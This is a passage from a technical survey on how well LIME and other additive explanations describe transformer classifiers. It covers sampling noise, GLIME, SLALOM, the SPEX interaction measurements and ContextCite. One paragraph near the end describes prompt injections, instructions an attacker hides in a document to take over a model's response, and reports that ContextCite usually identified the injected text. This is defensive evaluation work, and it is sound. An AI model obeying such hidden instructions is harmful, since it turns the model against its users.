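LIME's weights also contain noise when the number of copies is finite. *Green LIME* (2025), which applies the statistical theory of experimental design to LIME, traces this noise to the neighbourhood, which LIME redraws in each run unless the user fixes the random seed. Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but requires many more queries.

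The choice of masks matters only if the surrogate fits imperfectly. If the black box is additive, every large enough set of masks gives the same weights, apart from a tiny effect from the ridge penalty. Otherwise, no weights fit every masked copy exactly, and a different random set of masks gives different weights.

Mardaoui and Garreau's matrix gives a rough size for the noise. With a wide kernel and many more copies than words, a weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of about

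$$r\sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of copies and $r$ is the surrogate's typical error on a copy. If $r$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.0035 with 5,000 copies. LIME will then find a word with a weight of 0.3 in every run, but it may put words with weights around 0.003 in a different order each time. With 50 copies, the formula gives 0.035, and the true figure is higher because 50 copies are barely enough to fit a few dozen weights. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, each with 100 runs on the same review, the weights varied wildly with 50 copies and much less with 8,000.

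Strong interactions between words increase $r$, so LIME will need more copies to explain a transformer with such interactions at the same precision. More copies reduce the noise, but they don't make a weighted sum fit better.

#### Steadier versions of LIME

The best-known remedy comes from Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*. They ran LIME on ImageNet photos with ten random seeds and compared the 20 top-ranked super-pixels using the Jaccard index, the number of super-pixels that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With more than 2,000 copies and a kernel width of 0.25, the index was only about 0.4, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 super-pixels.

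Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to the kernel. In their formula for images, distance grows with the number of missing super-pixels. For a photo with 20 super-pixels, a copy that lacks half of them gets a kernel weight of around $10^{-70}$, and a copy that lacks only one gets about $10^{-7}$. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes all of LIME's weights toward zero, so their ranking is random. Text is less affected, since a half-masked text has a kernel weight of 0.50.

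GLIME fixes this by building the kernel into the sampling. It makes copies near the original more often and counts every copy equally. This converges to the same explanation as LIME but usually needs far fewer copies. The GLIME paper reports stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies at the same kernel width.

That figure may mislead, because at a width of 0.25 their formula keeps each super-pixel with a probability of about 0.9999999. Nearly every run of 400 copies would then contain only unaltered photos, and the runs would agree without revealing anything about the model. A width of 1 is a more sensible test, since the formula then keeps each super-pixel 73% of the time. LIME is also steadier at larger widths, but GLIME still needed fewer copies.

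Stability can also mean that a small change to the input leaves the explanation much the same. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) cites research in which small changes to a text made LIME's explanation unstable. Extra copies may not prevent this. Sometimes the explanation should change, because the model treats the new wording differently. Knab and colleagues point out that a user who sees an unstable explanation can't tell whether LIME or the model caused the instability.

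In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of stability on tables of numbers and categories, with 18 neural networks trained on six datasets. They added slight noise to a row and compared the five top-ranked features before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.878 for LIME and 0.903 for GLIME, a much smaller gain than on photos.

Their own method finds inputs on either side of the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and fits the surrogate to those. Its four versions scored between 0.901 and 0.932. The three best need the network's gradients, so they aren't black-box methods. The fourth uses only the network's outputs and scored 0.901, about the same as GLIME. The method also relies on tiny numerical changes to the input, which have no direct equivalent for words.

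Six of the 18 networks were TabTransformers, which apply attention to the features in a row. Averaging Khadka and colleagues' published scores by type of network gives LIME a stability of 0.93 on the TabTransformers and 0.80 on plain networks without attention. One dataset accounts for much of the gap, but when it is excluded, LIME is still more stable on the TabTransformers, at 0.97 against 0.90. At least on this kind of data, attention did not make LIME's explanations less stable.

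## Whether a sum of word weights can describe attention

Better sampling makes LIME's weights steadier, but it won't help if a sum of word weights is the wrong kind of description for attention. Leemann and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a slightly simplified transformer can't compute such a sum. They conclude that additive explanations of transformers, including LIME's, "cannot possess high fidelity", but the conclusion about LIME doesn't follow from the proof.

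### Why repeating a word breaks the sum

The theorem concerns a classifier's log odds, $F = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive class. Log odds have no upper or lower limit and are zero when the two classes are equally likely. If a classifier's log odds were additive and each "perfect" added 1.5, a review with "perfect" twice would score 1.5 higher than an otherwise identical review with it once.

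Now give a single attention layer, with no position vectors, a text that consists of "perfect" repeated $k$ times. All the tokens have the same embedding, so they also have the same query, key and value. Their scores are equal, and the softmax gives each an attention weight of $1/k$. The layer's weighted average is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

whatever $k$ is. The rest of the network receives this average and the token's own earlier vector, which doesn't depend on $k$ either. So the log odds are the same for one "perfect" as for a hundred, while an additive model would have to add 1.5 each time.

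Extra heads don't help, because each of them also averages identical vectors. Extra layers don't help either. After the first layer, every position holds the same vector, and that vector is the same for every text length, so the same argument applies to the second layer. In a GPT-style network, token $i$ averages over only the first $i$ tokens, but the average of identical vectors is still $v$.

Proposition 4.1 of the paper puts this in general terms. Let $w_i(t)$ be the weight of token $t$ at position $i$, and suppose at least one token has a non-zero weight somewhere after the first position. Then no choice of parameters makes a one-layer transformer satisfy

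$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

for every text up to a maximum length of two or more tokens. The only additive functions left are constants and functions of the first token alone. Corollary 4.3 extends the result to any number of layers.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) contains a closely related proof about counting. Without position vectors or GPT-style ordering, attention preserves only the proportion of each token, so "10" and "1100" get the same representation. By the same reasoning, writing a whole review twice would leave the output unchanged.

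Leemann and colleagues also give an example from a real four-layer BERT:

| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

An additive model with a separate weight for each position can match the first four rows, but only if "perfect" has a weight of zero in the second position. The model then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", where BERT returned 0.0. The average of 2.5 and −2.6 is −0.05, which is much closer.

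### Position vectors and special tokens

The proof leaves out position vectors, which nearly all text transformers have in some form. It also treats BERT's classification token as an ordinary token, so a text that repeats "perfect" contains only that word's token. In practice, BERT always puts the classification token in front of the text, so the vectors being averaged are not identical.

Either feature can reveal how many words there are. If $k$ copies of "perfect" and one special token have equal scores, the special token's attention weight is $1/(k+1)$, and the layer's output changes with $k$. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová studied this effect in *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), using one-layer networks without position vectors. The networks had to report how often each token appeared in a sequence of ten. Without a start token, networks with softmax attention came close to full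 accuracy only if the embeddings and the feed-forward layer were both larger than the vocabulary. With a start token, one network reached 99.9% accuracy with two hidden neurons, and the attention on the start token served as its count.

Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that position vectors could in theory let a network distinguish texts of different lengths. They argue that the feed-forward network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than the number of arbitrary input-output pairs a network of BERT's size can store. But an additive rule doesn't require storing arbitrary pairs, because a network that has the average word weight and the number of words only has to multiply them to get the sum.

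*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate of the difficulty. In one of its constructions, the last token attends only to copies of itself, and the network recovers the count $x$ from a quantity proportional to $1/x$. This takes a feed-forward network whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is far slower than exponential growth. Long texts still require a wide network, and Yehudai and colleagues argue that the construction is hard to learn in practice.

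A special token can even make attention almost additive without any inversion. Let the classification token have a value of 0 and an exponentiated score of 1,000. Let every word have an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 1,000 times its weight $w$. A single head then returns

$$\frac{1000 \sum_i w(t_i)}{1000 + n}$$

for a text of $n$ words. For any text of up to 30 words, that is between 97% and 99.9% of the additive answer. It is never exactly equal to it, so an exact theorem could still rule it out, but a sum would describe this network very well.

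Trained models sometimes concentrate attention on one token. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) cites a finding that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 goes to the first token. It also reports that adding a start token fixed some counting failures in networks without position vectors. So the architecture allows near-additive behaviour, but whether training produces it has to be tested.

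### A surrogate with two numbers per token

To replace the weighted sum, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. Each token gets a value $v$, which is the log odds it would produce alone, and an importance $s$, which determines its share when it competes with other tokens:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp s(t_i)}{\sum_j \exp s(t_j)}$$

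SLALOM is a one-head attention layer in which each token has a fixed score, called its importance, and a value that is a single number. Adding the same amount to every importance doesn't change the output, so SLALOM fixes their sum.

Suppose a text has three words. Word a has $v = 2$ and $\exp s = 3$, word b has $v = -2$ and $\exp s = 1$, and word c has $v = 0$ and $\exp s = 1$.

| Words present | Calculation | Log odds |
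|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | (6 − 2 + 0) / 5 | 0.8 |
| a, b | (6 − 2) / 4 | 1.0 |
| a, c | (6 + 0) / 4 | 1.5 |
| b, c | (−2 + 0) / 2 | −1.0 |
| a | 6 / 3 | 2.0 |
| b | −2 / 1 | −2.0 |
| c | 0 / 1 | 0.0 |

Deleting c from the full text raises the output by 0.2, and deleting a lowers it by 1.8. If these effects added up, deleting both would give 0.8 + 0.2 − 1.8 = −0.8, but the actual output is −2.0.

Word c scores zero alone, but adding it to a and b lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.8, and adding it to b alone raises the output from −2.0 to −1.0. It takes attention away from the other words, which moves the output toward zero whether it was positive or negative. No single signed weight for c is right in both cases.

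The size of the departure from additivity has a simple formula. If the words in a set $S$ together hold a share $A$ of the attention, deleting them lowers the output by

$$F - F_{-S} = \frac{1}{1-A} \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\,(v_i - F)$$

Without the factor $1/(1-A)$, the effects of deleting words would add up. The factor is close to 1 when the deleted words hold little attention and becomes very large when they hold almost all of it. In the example, a and c hold 0.8 of the attention, so their combined effect is five times the sum in the formula.

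SLALOM's two numbers can be recovered exactly if a model follows this rule. Querying each word alone gives its value, which is 2 for a, −2 for b and 0 for c. The pair "a b" returns 1.0, which is three-quarters of the way from b's value to a's, so a must have three times b's exponentiated importance. The pair "a c" gives c's importance relative to a's in the same way. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens this takes $2V-1$ queries, or five here. Leemann and colleagues found this minimal method numerically unstable, so in practice they fit SLALOM to thousands of outputs. One version uses random pairs of words from the text, and a slower one, designed for fidelity, uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

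SLALOM handles only one kind of interaction, competition between words for attention. Its output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values of the words present. If "not" and "bad" are both negative alone, SLALOM can't score "not bad" as positive. According to the paper itself, SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

### Transformers trained on an additive rule

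Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which the correct rule was additive. They gave ten words fixed weights, from 1.5 for "perfect" to −1.5 for "worst", including zero for words such as "the" and "movie". Each text was a string of about 15 words drawn at random from these ten. The sum of a text's weights gave the log odds of a positive label, and they drew the label at random with those odds.

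They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on this data, keeping position vectors and BERT's classification token, then tested them on texts that repeated "perfect". The true log odds rise by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers made no difference. Two-layer networks without attention matched the increase well.

This is good evidence that position vectors didn't lead these transformers to learn the full rule. But the test texts are very unlike the training texts, where "perfect" made up one word in twenty. A text of fifteen repetitions has true log odds of 22.5, while the log odds of a typical training text are within about 2.4 of zero. Training on the labels also did little to raise outputs that were already high, since a text with log odds of 6 has a positive label 99.75% of the time.

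The results on ordinary texts from the same dataset look less dramatic. Leemann and colleagues fitted surrogates to the transformers' outputs on 10,000 new texts for each of 12 combinations of model and depth. The mean squared error of a plain weighted sum ranged from 0.20 to 0.51. SLALOM's ranged from 0.07 to 0.28 and was lower in every case, though sometimes only slightly. For a one-layer GPT-2, SLALOM's error was 0.17 and the weighted sum's was 0.20.

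These errors can be judged against the variance of the true log odds in this dataset, which is about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied as much, a weighted sum would have an $R^2$ between about 0.91 and 0.96. If they varied half as much, which is plausible for models whose outputs level off, it would be between 0.82 and 0.93. In both cases, SLALOM is the better surrogate, but the weighted sum still explains most of the variance.

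The experiment also included a sum with a separate weight for each word at each position. It did worse than the plain sum in all 12 cases. The plain sum is a special case of it, so its form can't be the reason. It had 300 weights to estimate instead of 10, and a penalty on their size.

Another test applied SHAP to texts made up of the word "perfect" repeated. A correct account of the data would give each copy a score of 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, SHAP's scores were above 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. Leemann and colleagues conclude that additive methods can't recover the true rule from a transformer. That matters to scientists who hope to learn about data by explaining a model. But these transformers hadn't learned the rule, so an explanation that gave each copy 1.5 would have described them incorrectly.

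In the reverse setup, a two-layer DistilBERT trained on labels generated by a SLALOM rule learned the rule closely. The surrogate fitted to that model largely recovered the rule's values and importances.

### Real reviews

Leemann and colleagues trained the three models on 5,000 film reviews from IMDB and 5,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp. They then deleted up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's fidelity version had up to 70% less squared error than its closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs access to the network's internals. LIME, SHAP and the other additive explanations had larger errors, which were similar to one another. Leemann and colleagues suggest that these errors may reflect the limit of what any weighted sum can achieve.

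SLALOM's formula gives a reason to doubt that. In a 200-token review with equal attention on every token, ten deleted tokens hold 5% of the attention, so the factor $1/(1-A)$ is 1.05. A sum fitted close to the original review would then be off by only about 5% of the change, or 0.25% in squared error. The error would be much larger only if a few tokens held a large share of the attention.

Part of the gap may come from how the surrogates were fitted. SLALOM was fitted to copies with up to five tokens missing, which closely resemble the test texts. LIME's usual copies lack about half their distinct words, so its weights average over much more heavily altered texts. Finding out how well a weighted sum can do would require fitting one to the same lightly altered copies as SLALOM.

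The study also tested how well each method ranks the words. It used deletion and insertion tests like those for the scanned documents, but scored them by the area above the model's confidence curve. Unlike in the earlier tests, a good ranking therefore gets a high deletion score and a low insertion score.

The paper's best-known numbers, LIME's scores of 0.024 on BERT and 0.230 on GPT-2, are easy to misread because the table's caption calls them deletion scores. The accompanying text and the appendix make clear that they are insertion scores, so lower is better. The table below gives both insertion and deletion scores on the IMDB reviews, using the fidelity version of SLALOM.

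| Model | Test | LIME | SHAP | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Insertion (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| BERT | Deletion (higher is better) | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.901 |
| DistilBERT | Insertion | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| DistilBERT | Deletion | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.854 |
| GPT-2 | Insertion | 0.230 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| GPT-2 | Deletion | 0.479 | 0.859 | 0.844 |

LIME comes close to the best method on BERT and DistilBERT, although both models are transformers. It does badly on GPT-2 in both tests. This probably isn't because GPT-2 was the weakest classifier of the three on these reviews, with 74% accuracy. On Yelp, GPT-2 was as accurate as BERT, at 88%, and LIME's deletion score was still only 0.444, against 0.849 for SHAP.

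*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that LIME and SHAP share the same additive form and differ only in how they calculate the contributions. In the table, SHAP ranks GPT-2's tokens well, so the additive form can't be the cause of LIME's poor ranking. The cause must be another part of the procedure, perhaps how LIME makes and weights its altered copies of the input. These tests measure only how the words are ranked, so a good score doesn't show that the weights predict the output.

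Leemann and colleagues ran the same tests on a network without attention, which classified the IMDB reviews from their TF-IDF values. LIME beat SHAP on this network, with a deletion score of 0.948 against 0.802. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the two methods clearly rank in the opposite order on the transformers. If attention harmed additive explanations in general, SHAP should also have scored lower on the transformers than on this network, but it scored higher.

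SLALOM ranks tokens by a single number, $v \exp s$. The paper derives this from the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, which is proportional to $\exp s \,(v - F)$. It then drops the output, $F$, which is valid only when $F$ is zero. In the three-word example, the shortened formula gives c a score of zero, although deleting c changes the output by 0.2. SLALOM's results might therefore improve with the full expression.

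SLALOM's two numbers can also be useful when read separately. In a BERT model trained on film reviews, Leemann and colleagues looked for tokens with high importance and strongly negative values. Some of the tokens they found, including "maybe", "however" and "surprised", aren't negative in meaning. With four small edits, such as adding some of these words, they changed a review's classification from positive to negative while leaving its meaning essentially the same.

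### From the theorem to LIME

The theorem rules out exact equality across all texts, but LIME needs only an approximation on masked copies of one text. The proof compares one occurrence of "perfect" with two, a comparison LIME doesn't make by default because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

Exact equality is also a much stricter standard than anyone applies to other models. LIME normally fits probabilities, which aren't additive even in logistic regression. If two words each add 2 to the log odds, the probability goes from 0.50 with neither word to 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the first word adds 0.38 and the second only 0.10. Yet LIME found most of the right features for logistic regression in 2016.

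In the three-word example, the best sum fitted to all seven texts with equal weight is −0.4, plus 2.175 for a, −1.075 for b and 0.175 for c, and its $R^2$ is 0.94. So a sum can describe a model with high fidelity even if the model strictly follows SLALOM and the text is short enough for every word to matter. But this sum is misleading about c, because it gives c a small positive weight although deleting c from the full text raises the output.

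A longer text allows a more general calculation. Suppose a single head with a linear output gives equal attention to all $d$ words, and LIME deletes words in its usual way. When $m$ words remain, the output is the plain average of their values. Write $u_i$ for the difference between word $i$'s value and the average value in the full text, and $U$ for the total of the $u_i$ that remain. The output then differs from the full-text average by $U/m$, while the best weighted sum can only offer a fixed multiple of $U$. The variance of $U$ is proportional to $m(d-m)$, and with $\pi_m$ as the kernel weight, the best sum achieves

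$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_m \pi_m (d-m)\right)^2}{\sum_m \pi_m\, m(d-m)\;\sum_m \pi_m \frac{d-m}{m}}$$

where $m$ runs from 1 to $d-1$. The words' values cancel out, so the result is the same for any text whose words don't all have equal values. With 40 words and LIME's default kernel, $R^2$ is about 0.8. With a kernel width of 0.1, it is about 0.98.

The mechanism in the proof leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained by LIME at the default setting, mainly because each remaining word counts for more as the others disappear. This loss is moderate, and it nearly vanishes when the copies stay close to the original. LIME also ranks every word in this calculation correctly, since the weights are proportional to the $u_i$.

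The loss disappears completely under a different removal rule. Instead of deleting a word, replace it with a placeholder that has the same attention score. The softmax's denominator then stays constant, whichever words are missing. If $\tilde v$ is the placeholder's value, and all values are single numbers after the output row, the output for a mask $z'$ is

$$F(z') = \tilde v + \sum_t z'_t\, \alpha_t\,(v_t - \tilde v)$$

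This is a constant plus a fixed contribution for each word present, so a weighted sum would fit it with an $R^2$ of 1. Each weight would be the word's attention multiplied by the difference between the word's value and the placeholder's. The network hasn't changed, and its attention weights still sum to one, so whether a sum can describe this layer depends on how the words are removed.

A single placeholder can match every word's score only if the words have similar scores. In the three-word example, a placeholder with $v = 0$ and $\exp s = 1$ matches b and c. Replacing b raises the output from 0.8 to 1.2, replacing c changes nothing, and replacing both changes the output by the sum of the two effects. Word a has $\exp s = 3$, so replacing it shrinks the denominator from 5 to 3. Replacing a alone gives an output of −0.67. Replacing both a and b gives 0, but adding their separate effects predicts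 −0.27.

The approximate formula from Lopardo and colleagues has the same form, because their long padded inputs also keep the denominator nearly constant.

None of this automatically carries over to a full transformer, for the same reasons that the formula is limited to one layer. Even with a perfectly chosen placeholder, a deep network could be far from additive because of how its layers combine words, not because attention weights sum to one.

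Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured something close to this on trained transformers that read a short text and return a probability for each option on a list, such as the possible intentions behind a user's request. Brom divided each text into at most eight words or groups of words, which gives at most 256 masks, and ran the open-weight model Laya on all of them, so there was no sampling noise. Like Leemann and colleagues, Brom used log odds in the analysis.

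A surrogate with a weight for each unit and each pair of units explained most of the variation. Across 1,000 texts in each of two languages, the median share explained was between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the model version and the language. When Brom instead built the same kind of formula from the effects of adding single units and pairs to an empty text, the formula did worse than predicting the average. This favours methods like LIME, which fit their weights to many masks at once, over methods that add up effects measured from a single starting point.

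Brom also tried to make a model additive by replacing its final part with one that adds up a separate contribution from each position. Accuracy fell by 28.7 percentage points in Portuguese and 31.8 in English. Even that model wasn't a sum over words, because its earlier layers mixed information between positions. The drop suggests that these models rely on combining words in ways that a sum can't replace. But building a classifier that is a sum for every text is much harder than approximating an existing one around a single text. For that approximation, the shares of 0.86 to 0.93 are an upper limit for LIME's surrogate, because they include pair terms that it lacks.

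## How much word interactions matter in trained language models

Brom's surrogate had a term for each pair of units, which let it represent interactions. Two words interact when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. With $F$ as the model's output for a mask, the size of the interaction is

$$I = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first only}) - F(\text{second only}) + F(\text{neither})$$

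which is zero for any additive model.

The sentence "This is not bad." from the 2016 position paper is a simple case. The numbers below are illustrative, and the last column gives the best weighted sum if all four masks count equally.

| "not" | "bad" | Model output | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8. The best-fitting sum has a constant of 0.3 and adds 0.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Its squared errors total 0.16, compared with 0.32 for a surrogate that always gives the average, so $R^2$ is 0.5. As in the earlier version of this example, "bad" gets zero because its two opposite effects cancel out.

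LIME's default kernel changes this result. If each mask counts once, weighted by the kernel, the text with neither word has almost no effect on the fit, and the coefficients are 0.8 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". Both are positive, as they were for the LSTM in the position paper, and the surrogate now matches the model's outputs on the other three texts almost exactly.

LIME explains each text separately, so it can give "bad" a negative weight in "This is bad." and a positive one here. Ribeiro and colleagues list this as a difficulty for users, because explanations of different predictions may seem to contradict each other.

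Networks without attention can also have interactions. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, found one in a convolutional network's classification of the Eskimo dog photo described earlier. LIME gave two regions of the photo weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. But when only the first region was visible and mean colours filled the rest, restoring the second raised the probability by just 4 percentage points. The two regions were largely redundant, which is also an interaction.

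### Measuring interactions with SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured how much of a language model's behaviour a weighted sum misses. They treat the model's output as a function of the on/off list, and write that function as a Fourier expansion:

$$F(z') = \sum_{S} c_S\,(-1)^{k_S(z')}$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ of words, including single words and the empty group. Here $k_S(z')$ is the number of words in $S$ that the mask keeps, so each term is added when $k_S(z')$ is even and subtracted when it is odd. Any function of the mask has exactly one such expansion.

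In the "not bad" example, the coefficients are 0.5 for the empty group, −0.2 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. The expansion gives 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1 for "bad" alone.

The expansion is useful here because the variance of the output over all masks equals the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the empty group. A weighted sum can reproduce only the single-word terms, so the best one has

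$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_{|S|=1} c_S^2}{\sum_{|S|\ge 1} c_S^2}$$

For "not bad" this is 0.04 / 0.08, or 0.5 as before. The rest of the variance comes from interactions.

A text of 100 words has about $10^{30}$ groups of words, too many to estimate a coefficient for each. SPEX assumes that most coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small groups, which earlier theory and experiments support. It chooses masks in structured batches so that each batch's outputs yield 256 sums of coefficients. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, SPEX can identify its group by flipping the on/off entries of selected words throughout the batch. The coefficient's sign reverses if an odd number of its words were flipped, so the pattern of reversals shows which words are in the group. An error-correcting code from digital communications allows for some misread signs. SPEX then subtracts the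 coefficient from the sums that contain it, which may leave another coefficient as the only large one in its sum.

The experiments used three datasets:

- 160 film reviews, with words as units. A DistilBERT model classified them, and the output was its raw score for "positive", before the softmax.
- 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as units.
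- 100 questions from DROP, which require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, with words as units.

Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, answered the questions. The output being explained was the average log probability per token of its original answer. Kang and colleagues replaced removed units with the unknown-word token and tested each surrogate on 10,000 random masks per text that removed about half the units on average. The table gives the average $R^2$. The "all pairs" surrogate has a weight for every unit and every pair, so it was feasible only for short inputs.

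| Dataset | Number of units | LIME | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 |
| | 128–255 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| | 512–1013 | 0.61 | – | 0.73 |
| | 1024–2047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | 64–127 | 0.30 | – | 0.51 |
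| | 128–255 | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| | 256–511 | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |
| | 512–1023 | 0.46 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

According to the paper's abstract, SPEX's advantage on large inputs is up to 20%, but the gap in $R^2$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.49 across the whole table.

LIME's kernel doesn't explain its lower scores. Kang and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum without a kernel, using random masks like those in the test. It scored within 0.02 of LIME in every group except HotpotQA with 16–31 sentences, where it reached 0.49. This fit is close to the best any weighted sum can do on these masks, so its shortfall is a fair estimate of how much interactions matter. Interactions account for roughly 16% to 41% of the variation on film reviews, 47% to 62% on HotpotQA and 52% to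 71% on DROP. These shares could differ with lighter masking.

SHAP, which is also additive, had a negative $R^2$ in most groups, falling to −17 on the longest reviews. Its weights must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty texts. That is different from predicting the outputs for random masks, so a low $R^2$ for one additive method doesn't prove that word interactions are strong.

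SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is unsurprising, because a text of up to 14 words has fewer possible masks than the queries SPEX makes. On DROP, it leaves a third to a half of the variation unexplained. Either the texts there have too many important interactions for its method, or it needs more than the roughly 28,000 to 39,000 queries it made for each text.

For film reviews, interactions between pairs of words account for most of the variation that LIME misses. Adding pairs raises $R^2$ from 0.67 to 0.90 on reviews of 32–63 words. The shortest HotpotQA inputs also depend on larger groups of words, since adding triples raises $R^2$ from 0.63 to 0.77 and adding groups of four raises it to 0.84.

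This study tests only transformers, so it can't show how strongly words would interact in a network without attention. It does cast doubt on the idea that the fit is poor because attention weights must sum to one. In a 400-word review, nearly all random masks keep between 45% and 55% of the words. If a single layer spread its attention evenly over the kept words, its denominator would hardly change, and a weighted sum would have an $R^2$ above 0.99. LIME's $R^2$ of 0.62 must therefore have another cause, such as a few words holding most of the attention or the network combining words into phrases.

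Some interactions are easy to recognise, such as "never fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". SPEX identifies the pair, while single-word methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive weights. Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. When asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model toward the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

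### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

SPEX makes about 16,000 to 43,000 queries per text, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by using the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. On film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from an important group were also important.

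Decision trees suit this pattern because they split on one word and then, within each branch, on other words that matter there. ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks and trains hundreds or thousands of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the combined trees and keeps the largest, without querying the model again. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit.

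ProxySPEX matched SPEX's $R^2$ with about a tenth of the queries. For a 300-word text, the tests used between about 5,000 and 20,000 masks. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX improved on a lasso-fitted weighted sum by roughly 15% to 25% on average when both used the same masks. The weighted sum soon stopped improving as they added masks, while ProxySPEX continued to improve, which is further evidence that the additive form limited the weighted sum's performance.

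They also used each surrogate to choose the units whose removal would change the model's output most. The units chosen with ProxySPEX had over 20% more influence than those chosen with the weighted sum. On this budget, however, SPEX beat the weighted sum only on film reviews. Modelling interactions can therefore make an explanation worse if there are too few queries to estimate them.

ProxySPEX's trees did badly in a simulation with ten interactions of five inputs each and no smaller effects within them. No single input had an average effect, so nothing indicated where to split first.

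### Where a weighted sum does well

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fitted weighted sums to language models with much better results. The method traces a statement in a model's answer to the sentences in the supplied documents that caused it. It deletes random sets of sentences, measures the probability that the model would still produce the same statement, converts that probability to log odds, and fits a weighted sum with lasso. This is nearly LIME, but without a kernel and with log odds in place of probabilities.

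In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences mainly determined the answer, and removing both changed the log odds by about the sum of their separate effects. Lasso could fit the surrogate with only 32 altered copies of the text, fewer than the number of sentences, because nearly all the weights were close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same sparsity more widely. For most statements, only a few sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed on their own.

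With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative tested, including adding up the model's attention weights for each sentence. The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. The attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another transformer, so the black-box method was more consistent across the two models than the one that read their internals. ContextCite also beat the alternatives in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, so it may work on large transformers too.

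Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's response, so the right answer is known when testing an explanation method on them. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of hand-written attacks and 85% of attacks generated by optimisation. These cases favour a weighted sum because one passage determines the output almost by itself.

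Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly measured how well the surrogate ranked the effects of different deletions, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a high $R^2$. They also plotted predicted against actual log odds for random examples from three datasets, and described the fit as broadly faithful. They didn't plot HotpotQA, where LIME had trouble with sentences in the SPEX study.

### What separates the cases

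Larger units help, but they don't guarantee a good fit. On DROP, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less well with words than with sentences. They suggest that an answer depends on more words than sentences, or that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. But in the SPEX study, LIME's $R^2$ was higher for words in film reviews than for sentences in HotpotQA.

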